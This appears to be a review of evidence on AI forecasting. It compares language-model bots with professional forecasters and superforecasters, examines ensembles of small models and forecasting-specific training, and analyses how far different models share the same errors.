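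The institute accepts that dataset questions may favour machines and regards market questions as the better test of human-like judgement. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Half of the market questions are also nearly settled, with market prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for anyone to show skill.

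These complaints apply to only some of the questions, and Good Judgment's clients are not the only people with forecasting questions worth answering. But the complaints do limit what a high overall score can show. A system could earn one largely by handling statistics well and staying close to market prices, and it would then have little to offer on a new kind of event that has no relevant statistics or market price.

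### FutureEval's fresh human benchmark

The Metaculus contest avoids several of these problems. Metaculus staff write most of the questions by hand, people and bots answer them in the same week, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

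Wilson gives the scores below for each round in which professionals took part. A score of −20 means the bot team gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened.

| Round | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
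| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval was calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result, but it is less certain because its interval is wider. Pooling the two 2026 rounds gives an average of about −1, with a range from −4 to 2. The professionals may still have a small lead, but a lead as large as in 2025 is very unlikely.

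The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four rounds. Metaculus then ran no comparison with professionals for about six months, and when comparisons resumed, most of the gap between bots and professionals had closed. Better models partly explain this, and the software around them also began to matter more. In the second quarter of 2025, one of Metaculus' own bots, which used a single standard prompt with o3, came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best bot of that kind came 18th.

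Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that Metaculus' professionals had led in every round "by a large margin". That fairly describes most rounds up to mid-2025 but was out of date for the 2026 rounds.

The spring gap also varied by question type. The bots trailed the professionals by 2.5 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on questions with numeric answers. The professionals did better on 64% of all questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus cautions against drawing strong conclusions from groups this small. Still, milestone forecasts are usually yes-or-no, and on those questions the professionals led by twice their overall margin.

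### Averaging helped the bots more than the people

The professionals led by more as individuals than as a team. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in the spring round. On the 99 shared questions they averaged 22.6 points, on a scale that compares each forecaster with all the others. The leading bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5. Six members of the bot team finished in the top twenty and averaged about 18, and the other four ranked lower. The average professional was therefore ahead of the average member of the bot team by about 4.6 points or more, compared with a gap of 1.25 points between the teams.

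Combining forecasts evidently helped the bots more than it helped the professionals. One likely reason is that the professionals could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each person's forecast already included much of the information that Metaculus would otherwise have pooled by taking their median. The bots worked separately and their forecasts were noisier, so taking the median removed more noise.

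It is a little surprising that the bots still had so much error they did not share. In a survey after the round, nine of the ten best-placed respondents said their final forecasts used the same model, GPT-5.4, often alongside others. Different searches, prompts and ways of combining answers must have produced some useful variety, though the size of the bots' remaining shared error needs to be measured directly.

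### Why more bots made a worse team

Metaculus also tried bot teams of different sizes, adding bots in order of their rank on the questions that the professionals had not answered. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, and the team of four did best, though the differences between these small teams were mostly noise. Accuracy fell as teams grew from ten to about 50 bots, then levelled off. The pattern was stronger in summer, when the top ten scored −0.26, every team of 30 or more did worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

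Almost all of the benefit came from adding the second bot. This is expected when forecasters make many of the same errors, because the effective number of forecasters soon stops growing. But correlation alone can't explain why the larger teams did worse, since adding equally good forecasters with the same correlation should leave the average no less accurate. The larger teams must have done worse because the added bots were weaker.

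The weaker bots were probably also too similar to one another to improve the team. More than a third of the spring field were Metaculus' own bots, which ran different models, some of them quite old, but used the same prompt and generally the same news service. A weaker forecaster can improve a team by making different mistakes, but dozens of weak forecasters who read the same articles and follow the same instructions can outvote the good ones. Taking the median protects a team from a few wild forecasts, but not from a majority of weak forecasters.

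The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of size alone. A team of 50 bots as good as the top ten might do well, but nobody has had 50 such bots to test. *AI forecasting in 2026* recommends that people who build ensembles combine three to seven varied runs from different families of models. Mannes and colleagues found a similar number, three to six people, sufficient in human crowds.

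### Parity claims from past questions

In November 2025, before the live results, *AIA Forecaster* claimed that language models can match expert forecasters. On two ForecastBench rounds, its system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. However, the system made its forecasts after the outcomes were known and had to search the web as if it were still 2024.

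Such a test is called a backtest. It is popular because, as Paleka and colleagues note, a live test can take months or longer to produce a score. But a backtest's result is reliable only if the system sees no information about the outcome. The developers of AIA Forecaster found that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Even this small amount could matter, because the system's lead over the superforecasters was only 0.003, and learning the answers to about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce it. If the system read 30 search results per question and the leaks were spread at random, about 39% of the questions would have at least one leak. Many leaks would give away little, and they may have clustered in a few questions, so these figures are not evidence that the result is wrong.

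In another backtest, on 177 Metaculus questions, a system scored better than the human crowd only after statistical recalibration. Its Brier score was 0.0999 before recalibration, worse than the crowd's 0.0952, and 0.0934 afterwards. Its developers reported that it had beaten the crowd, but they did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts in the same way, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

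AIA Forecaster also had a live test on 64 prediction markets in August 2025. It scored 0.100, but its developers acknowledged that 64 questions were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. On a harder set of questions from busy markets, it did worse than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than the price alone. Its forecasts evidently contained information that the price did not reflect. That result supports using such a system alongside a human crowd rather than in place of one.

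Later live results have made the claim of parity more believable, but they come from other systems and newer models, so they can't show that this system had reached parity in 2025. That year, the best bots in the live Metaculus contest still trailed the professionals by 20 points.

### Which crowds the models have matched

The first human benchmark that language models overtook was the public's median forecast, in 2025, and their lead over it on ForecastBench has widened since. The next benchmark was the Metaculus community's combined forecast, which is much harder to beat. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 models without special forecasting software were approaching the community's accuracy but were still well short of the professionals'.

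Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, are harder to interpret because most entrants answer only some of the questions, which keeps their totals down. One of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%, but 33rd place is below the middle among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. By August, bots with better software held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. Alexander counts the Cup as evidence that AI now equals or beats the best people. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in spring, is more cautious and compares such results to exhibition matches.

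The best-supported claim about bots against selected forecasters is that a team of about ten leading bots comes within a few points of ten professionals on questions that resolve within a few months. The professionals were a strong crowd, since they had discussed the questions and had three days for each. The ForecastBench result covers many more questions, but it mixes statistical questions with ones that have a market price attached, and its superforecasters were a weaker crowd, with about eight people per question working largely alone.

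No published live test has compared AI systems with a superforecaster team that debates a question and updates its forecast for months. It is also unclear how AI compares with skilled forecasters on conditional questions, such as how a particular law would affect the chance of a recession. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts whom Alexander consulted a year later thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

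The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of results on long-range forecasts. Since 2024, ForecastBench has collected forecasts for dates up to ten years ahead, but its first three-year questions will not resolve until July 2027, and its first ten-year questions will not resolve until 2034.

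## Whether many small models can replace a few large ones

The bots that came close to professional forecasters in spring 2026 mostly ran on GPT-5.4, a large commercial model. A small model has roughly 7 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs on a single machine for a fraction of the price. An organiser might hope to match a few large models by combining many small ones, since averaging forecasts cancels errors that the models don't share.

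Nobody has shown that a crowd of small models without special training in forecasting can match a strong human crowd. The twelve-model ensemble that roughly tied with a public crowd included some small models, but also GPT-4. Single small models trained to forecast have done much better.

### Fifteen models without the news

Douven ran the most direct test of small models as a crowd. Five of his 15 models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4 14B. The other ten were cloud models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, including some of the strongest available, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and some cheaper ones, such as GPT-5.4 Mini.

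The 254 questions came from Manifold, a site where people bet play money, and each had attracted at least 75 traders. Each model had to estimate, without searching the web, the probability that a statement would prove true. One statement was that the Doomsday Clock would stand at 60 seconds or less to midnight by the end of January 2026.

All the questions had resolved by March 2026, and the newest models had training data up to August 2025, so some of the answers could have been in the training data. Douven therefore set apart 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, too late for their answers to be in any model's training data. His initial set of 208 included 48 of these, and he collected another 46.

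### How much of the large models' lead was memory

The table gives the Brier score of each crowd's mean forecast.

| Questions | Five small models | Ten cloud models | Small crowd's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial 208 | 0.345 | 0.254 | 35.8% |
| 94 resolved after every cutoff | 0.340 | 0.312 | 8.9% |

The small models' score hardly changed. Only Qwen among them had a cutoff late enough to have seen any answers, and only for 27 questions, so the small crowd works as a rough control. The 94 questions were no harder for models that could not know the outcomes, but the cloud models did much worse on them. This suggests that a good part of the cloud models' earlier lead came from remembered answers. Their knowledge was also more out of date for the later questions, which may explain some of the fall.

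Individual models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff, but for only 44% of those that resolved later. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th of 15 models on the initial questions to sixth on the 94 questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth.

Checking for unusually confident forecasts would have missed some cases in which models might have seen the questions. On such questions, two Gemini models gave more extreme probabilities, while the Claude models' forecasts were more accurate without being more extreme.

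The 8.9% figure is rough. With medians instead of means, the gap was 3.1% on the 94 questions and 13.4% on the 48 of them from the initial set.

### Two crowds that lost to "50%"

The crowd of small models scored almost as well as the crowd of large ones (0.340 against 0.312, where lower is better), but mainly because the large models' crowd also forecast poorly. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is better than either crowd. Each of the 15 models scored worse than 0.264 on these questions.

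Suppose a forecaster always stays a distance $d$ from 50% and is on the right side half the time. The Brier score is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-d)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5+d)^2 = 0.25 + d^2.$$

The mean forecast of all 15 models scored 0.313 and was on the right side of 50% for 48 of the 94 questions, which is about what one would get by forecasting 25% or 75% on coin tosses. Averaging could not correct this because the models were often confidently wrong in the same direction.

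The result is weak evidence about small models that can read the news, because Mistral's training data ended in March 2023, up to three years before the events it was forecasting.

### Learning which models to trust

Douven also let software learn how to combine the models, in place of weighting them equally. His best learned aggregator was a logistic regression, which multiplies each model's probability by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total to a probability:

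$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1p_1 + \dots + w_{15}p_{15})}}.$$

He fitted the weights to the 160 questions outside the clean subset and tested them on the 94 questions in it. The weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain mean. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, while a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those models lowered the combined forecast.

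A negative weight can make sense when a model tends to give higher probabilities to events that do not happen than to events that do, as all five small models did on the initial questions. The weight reverses the model's forecasts, which helps only as long as that tendency continues.

Most of the improvement can be explained by the regression moving forecasts closer to 50%. Replacing every forecast with 50% would have cut the score from 0.313 to 0.25, which is nearly nine tenths of the gain. The regression beat the plain mean on 46 of the 94 questions, as many as a constant 50% forecast would have. Douven also found a formula using only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku, that scored 0.243, and it can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. The regression ranked events somewhat better than chance, so it did more than move forecasts toward 50%. But its lead of 0.009 over a constant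 50% is too small to mean much on 94 questions.

The weights are probably fragile, and Douven acknowledges that they might not be stable. The regression fits 16 numbers to 160 questions, and when models give similar forecasts, a few different outcomes can change the weights a lot. The cloud models might also have seen the answers to those questions, so the regression may have been fitted to errors unlike those the models would make on new events. The rank correlation between a model's weight and the distinctness of its errors is 0.48, which falls just short of statistical significance with only 15 models. Douven's other learned aggregator, a small neural network, scored 0.264, worse than always forecasting 50%.

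More data helps somewhat. On 4,974 questions, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that an optimised pool of language models scored 0.087, against 0.095 for the best single model (lower is better). A recalibrated forecast from outside the models scored better than the pool, at 0.076. Adding the models to that forecast improved it to 0.073, and several more flexible ways of learning the weights did about equally well.

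### Market prices on the day each model's knowledge stopped

Comparing a model with a market's closing price is unfair because traders keep getting new information until the market closes, so Douven used the Manifold price at each model's knowledge cutoff. On the initial 208 questions, the models' Brier scores (lower is better) were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. The mean of all 15 models scored 0.266, and the market in August 2025 scored 0.132.

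This factor of two reflects more than human foresight. About three quarters of the questions had already resolved by August 2025, so the "price at cutoff" was often a price from just before the answer came out. The models could also have learned those answers in training, but they evidently recalled many of them poorly.

For the small models with the earliest cutoffs, no question had resolved yet, so both the models and the market had to forecast. The market scored about 0.22 to 0.23, only a little better than forecasting 50% every time, and some of its prices were the question writer's opening guess. The small models scored between 0.36 and 0.41. They lost badly because they were overconfident, so the traders did not need much skill to beat them.

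### Training a small model on what happened

Developers can also train a small model to forecast through reinforcement learning, which needs no human examples of good forecasting. They give the model a question that has since resolved, along with news from before the forecast date. The model reasons about the question and produces a probability, which software scores against the outcome. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of reasoning that scored well more likely.

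In a common version, the model answers each question several times. Suppose four attempts end in 20%, 40%, 60% and 70%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative of the squared error, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.09. The average is −0.31, so training favours the last two attempts and discourages the others. The model can learn very little from one question, because the event may have been a fluke and 20% a sensible forecast. Over thousands of questions the flukes tend to cancel out, and the model gets the most reward by reporting its best estimate of each probability.

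Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. On 1,265 later questions, training cut its Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding about 100,000 automatically written questions and combining seven runs brought it to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

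The way the reward was calculated affected how extreme the forecasts were. A standard method divides each attempt's reward by the spread of rewards on that question, so a disastrous forecast counts for little more than a slightly poor one. The model trained that way put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 8% were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched to Chinese or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for that too.

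### Scores against larger models

Later projects used newer models and different training questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that software had written from news articles. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to run its own searches before forecasting. The model uses only 3 billion of those parameters at a time, so it takes little compute to run. The table also includes Lightning Rod Labs' test of its own commercial model, Foresight-32B.

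| Trained model | Test questions | Its Brier score | A larger model | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B (2025), seven runs | 1,265, Polymarket | 0.190 | o1: 0.202 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293, Metaculus | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 | – |
| Foresight-32B | 251, Polymarket | 0.199 | o3: 0.205 | – |
| 35B with search | 265, Polymarket | 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.256 | 0.189 |

The trained model outperforms the larger one in every row, though some of the differences are tiny, and newer models now outperform all four of the larger ones. In both rows with a market price, the market outperformed both models by a clear margin.

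In the last row, one model narrowly beat the other, but both did worse than always forecasting 50%. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. Their filters against leaked answers also blocked many pages. When asked on 11 June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month, the trained model looked up his 2024 campaign positions and considered what he would do if elected. It forecast 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast still earned an excellent score of 0.04.

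*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained an even smaller model, OpenForecaster 8B, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. The questions required free-text answers, such as the name of the person who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut that to 4%.

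On 302 free-text questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, training improved its performance, but a few larger models still did better. The Metaculus result is more relevant here because milestone forecasts are usually yes-or-no questions.

### Lightning Rod's entries on public benchmarks

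Lightning Rod Labs sells trained forecasting models, and several of its staff worked on the two studies led by Turtel. The scores in the table come from the company's *Foresight-32B*, which describes its own test on 251 questions. The lead over o3 was 0.006, which is too small to distinguish from luck with so few questions.

Benchmarks run by others are better evidence. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reports that Foresight-v3, which it says runs on a single graphics processor, ranked fourth on ForecastBench's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The model scored 67.7 on the Brier Index (a Brier score of about 0.104), and the superforecasters scored 69.3 (about 0.094). The company says the superforecasters' lead over the model was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute did not name Foresight-v3 among the systems at parity with superforecasters in its announcement that month.

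Fourth place is still the best result for a small model against skilled people. It has the same weaknesses as every ForecastBench comparison, including that the superforecasts date from 2024 and that half of the questions came with a market price. A model trained to forecast may be good at using these prices, and the ranking doesn't show how well it would do without them.

Lightning Rod Labs' *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* claims that Foresight V3 ranked first on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark from the University of Chicago, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model there receives the same background information, so better search cannot explain a lead. The claim comes from the company that built the model, and the ranking may change as the leaderboard is updated.

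### More forecasts, more training or more news

A small system can improve by combining more forecasts, through training, or by using better information. Turtel and colleagues tested the first two separately in their 2026 experiment. On the Metaculus questions, untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.247, where lower is better. The median of seven untrained runs scored 0.239, and a single run after training scored 0.179. On a second set of 500 questions, the seven-run median was slightly worse than a single untrained run (0.248 against 0.243), while training improved the score to 0.198.

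Seven runs of one model share most of their errors, so they are a weak test of what a more varied crowd could do. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 different models, most of them large, on 100 yes-or-no questions. A vote of all 25 got 80 right. The single model with the best record got 79, and three models chosen to represent different styles of reasoning together got 81. The trio did better than 83% of randomly drawn trios and cost about 80% less than using all 25 models, but it beat the full vote by only one question.

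*The Lesson*, a page from a small online arena, compares six mostly cheap models on 27 betting markets. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score 0.030 better than the typical member's, 0.029 worse than the best member's and 0.105 worse than the market's. Twenty-seven markets is a very small sample, but the ensemble was much less accurate than the market.

Both trained and untrained models forecast much better when they have more information. Chandak and colleagues found that five short extracts from news articles raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across models of different sizes, even though every article was published at least a month before the outcome. Afifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which training raised a 120-billion-parameter model's Metaculus score by 7 points when it had research to read, but by only 3 when it did not. In their own tests, giving models the market price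 improved Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times more than any training did.

Much of what training teaches seems to be restraint. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), trained versions of a model were better calibrated than the original on 965 new questions and gave low probabilities much more often. OpenForecaster also became better calibrated on science and general-knowledge quizzes, which involve no forecasting. The Good Judgment Project's short course also helped people mainly by making their judgements less noisy. But a habit of giving low probabilities could make forecasts less accurate on a topic where change is fast.

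None of these studies tested a crowd of different small models that all had current news, so Douven's poor result does not rule out good forecasts from such a crowd. Ideally, the test would also use models trained on different questions.

### What the savings are worth

Afifi and colleagues estimate that each forecast costs about 1.1 cents with their trained model and 24 cents with Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the cost is for input, because each model reads about 36,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and evidence and writes about 2,200. In *Foresight V4*, Lightning Rod Labs advertises 1,000 forecasts for $3.30 in the model's cheapest mode, about a sixth of GPT-5's price, and claims better accuracy.

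At Afifi and colleagues' prices, one Opus forecast costs as much as 22 forecasts from the small model. If the small model's errors correlate at 0.8 from run to run, those 22 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. Running the small model repeatedly therefore improves accuracy very little, and the savings would be better spent on a different model or on better evidence.

Low prices matter to someone who forecasts thousands of markets a day and updates whenever news breaks, but much less to someone forecasting AI milestones. A hundred milestone questions would cost about $24 with Opus, far less than an expert panel, so an organiser has little reason to accept a less accurate model. Small models have other advantages, such as running privately on an organisation's own computers.

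Small models might be more useful alongside large models than as replacements for them. In the five-model pool that Aitchison and colleagues studied, a specially trained open model was the second hardest to replace, after Grok 4, because its forecasts differed from those of the leading commercial models. That model was not small, at 120 billion parameters, but the same training might make a smaller model's forecasts similarly distinctive.

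## How far language models make the same mistakes, and what reduces it

Adding a model to an ensemble helps most when its errors differ from those of the models already in it. Studies using quizzes, numerical estimates and forecasts have found that models from rival companies share many of their errors, though the highest figure, which comes from forecasts, overstates the overlap.

### Picking the same wrong answer

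Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. They used two public leaderboards. The one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. Averaged across pairs of models, the rate was 60% on Helm, where random picking would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would give 13%.

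When two unrelated models of average accuracy both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Coming from the same company added only about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy made more difference on Helm. By Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Combining the most accurate models may therefore bring the least improvement.

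Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People fall for them too, but Kim and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Mistakes in an answer key also make two models appear to share an error when both give the right answer. Such cases would make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent errors, so they may explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy.

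When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors are only part of the reason, since weak models can also outvote a strong one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

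### Three companies' models on 568 forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the size and direction of models' forecasting errors, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer and counting matching wrong answers doesn't work. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and its background but no news. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, so a 70% forecast gives an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't.

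Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs.

Some of the answers were probably in the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident, and the correlation on the remaining questions was 0.78. This check would miss any answer that only one or two models had learned.

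All three models also gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The 0.77 correlation does not include this shared bias, because calculating a correlation first subtracts each model's average error.

### The outcome is part of both errors

A more serious problem is that the 0.77 figure includes outcome noise, as the economists' correlations did. Suppose Ana gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads and Ben gives it 40%. They err in opposite directions, but Spiro's method gives both of them negative errors (−0.4 and −0.6) if the coin lands heads and positive ones (+0.6 and +0.4) if it lands tails.

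If two forecasters each gave probabilities for many tosses of a fair coin, and their mistakes in those probabilities were independent and about 10 percentage points in size, their errors measured against the outcomes would still have a correlation of $0.25/0.26 = 0.96$. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, while each forecaster's own mistakes add only 0.01.

More generally, let $N$ be the average outcome noise, $s^2$ the variance of each forecaster's error around the true probability, and $r$ the correlation between those errors. The correlation that a researcher measures against outcomes is then

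$$R = \frac{N + r s^2}{N + s^2}.$$

The useful number for averaging is $r$, but calculating it from $R$ requires an estimate of $N$, the outcome noise. Spiro's data allow a rough one. The three models had an average Brier score of 0.175. Subtracting the part due to their lean leaves an error variance of about 0.163, and a typical pair of models shares 77% of that, or 0.125. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions. If all of the crowd's score were outcome noise, the models' avoidable errors would have a variance of 0.079, of which 0.041 would be shared, and $r$ would then be about 0.5 (0.041/0.079).

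The true value of $r$ could be higher or lower. Some of the crowd's score must come from its own mistakes, which would mean less outcome noise and a higher $r$. But the crowd could read news that the models didn't have, so more of the outcome may have been unpredictable for the models, which would lower $r$. A correlation of 0.5 still implies a great deal of shared error, since averaging even a very large group of such models would reduce error only about as much as averaging two independent forecasters.

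Spiro contrasts the models' error correlation of 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues. The contrast is fair only if both figures use the same statistic on the same questions, and Spiro did not calculate correlations between individual people on the 568 questions. A correlation as low as 0.2 would be surprising on those questions. If outcome noise were 0.084, two people with completely independent mistakes would show a correlation of 0.2 only if each had a Brier score of about 0.42, far worse than always answering 50%. Diebold and colleagues measured economists' growth forecasts against outcomes and found an error correlation of 0.80 to 0.84, slightly higher than Spiro's figure for models. Growth forecasts are a different task, so neither this result nor Spiro's comparison shows whether people or models share more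 error.

### Questions whose answers are already fixed

Questions about existing facts have no outcome noise. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models, 11 of them with fewer than 15 billion parameters, on 529 questions asking for rough estimates of quantities. Each model answered every question about 350 times, and the researchers measured errors in factors of ten.

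They separated a model's average error on a question from the variation between its attempts. For a typical model, the average errors accounted for 91% of the variance. The variation between attempts was almost independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, but averaging helped little because the attempts were scattered around the same wrong value. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if the answers had been scattered around the right value.

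Different models also made similar errors, with a correlation of 0.59 between the errors in their single answers. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which shifted their answers towards about a million. This bias explained a median of only 17% of the variance in a model's average errors. After the researchers removed it, different models' average errors still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

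Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found less overlap among four small models. Despite the paper's title, they tested the models with a quiz on common misconceptions rather than with forecasts, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labeled about 1,000 items whose correct labels were known. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The table compares these results with Spiro's, and its last column applies the formula for the effective number of forecasters.

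| Task | Error correlation, same model | Error correlation, different models | Upper limit for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.7 independent members |
| Common misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Labelling items | – | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Forecasts, with outcome noise | – | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Forecasts, roughly corrected | – | 0.5 | 2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some studies measured the size of an error and others only whether an answer was wrong. In both studies that tested repeated runs, different models shared clearly less error than runs of the same model did, but they still shared a lot. An effective number of about two also fits the results for the Metaculus bot teams, where almost all of the gain came from adding a second bot.

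These studies can show that adding more models soon stops helping. Because none of them gave people the same questions, we can't conclude from them that a human crowd would have less shared error.

### Where the shared errors come from

Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes of the shared errors, but tests none of these explanations. Shared news sources and prompts could also contribute.

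Overlapping training text is an obvious possible cause of the shared errors, since all the large developers train on much of the public internet. The evidence is indirect, because nobody in these studies ran the direct test of training otherwise identical models on different text. Spiro's three models came from different companies and were given no news, but made similar errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than other pairs, which suggests a cause that affects the whole field. They point out that misleading questions or faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern. Their audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error only slightly.

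The evidence about later training is better. Developers usually train a model first to imitate good answers and then to prefer the better of two answers. Begin and colleagues compared copies of Tulu 3 saved before and after the preference stage. The correlation between repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

But the experiment compared repeated runs of one model. It shows that preference training made the model's answers agree more often from run to run, not that it made different companies' models more alike. The higher correlation may not be harmful. The larger model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, and correlation rises when a model's answers vary less between runs, even if its average error is no worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore credit a change with reducing shared error only if the error common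 to all runs falls and the team becomes more accurate.

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, can make its runs less correlated but also less accurate. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between runs fell from 0.85 to 0.54, and accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21 and accuracy was 62%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that temperature changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

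Sharing a prompt matters somewhat more. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73% instead of 70%, a difference well within the margin of error. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, some of the models' runs accidentally used an older prompt and others a revised one. Runs with the same prompt tended to miss in the same direction, but in the six models affected, the prompt accounted for no more than 11% of the variance in errors.

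The effect of shared news is harder to isolate, because an article can either inform or mislead every model that reads it. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model discuss forecasts. When all the copies had read the same documents, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. More disagreement survived when each copy had some documents of its own. Most of the disagreement before discussion remained when the researchers set the temperature to zero, so it came mainly from the documents rather than from random word choices.

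### Different models or more runs of one

If most of a model's error is the same on every run, adding a different model should reduce the error more than running the same model again. In the estimation experiment, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one of them. That is about four times the reduction from running one model thirty times. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team that used only the most accurate model in the mixture.

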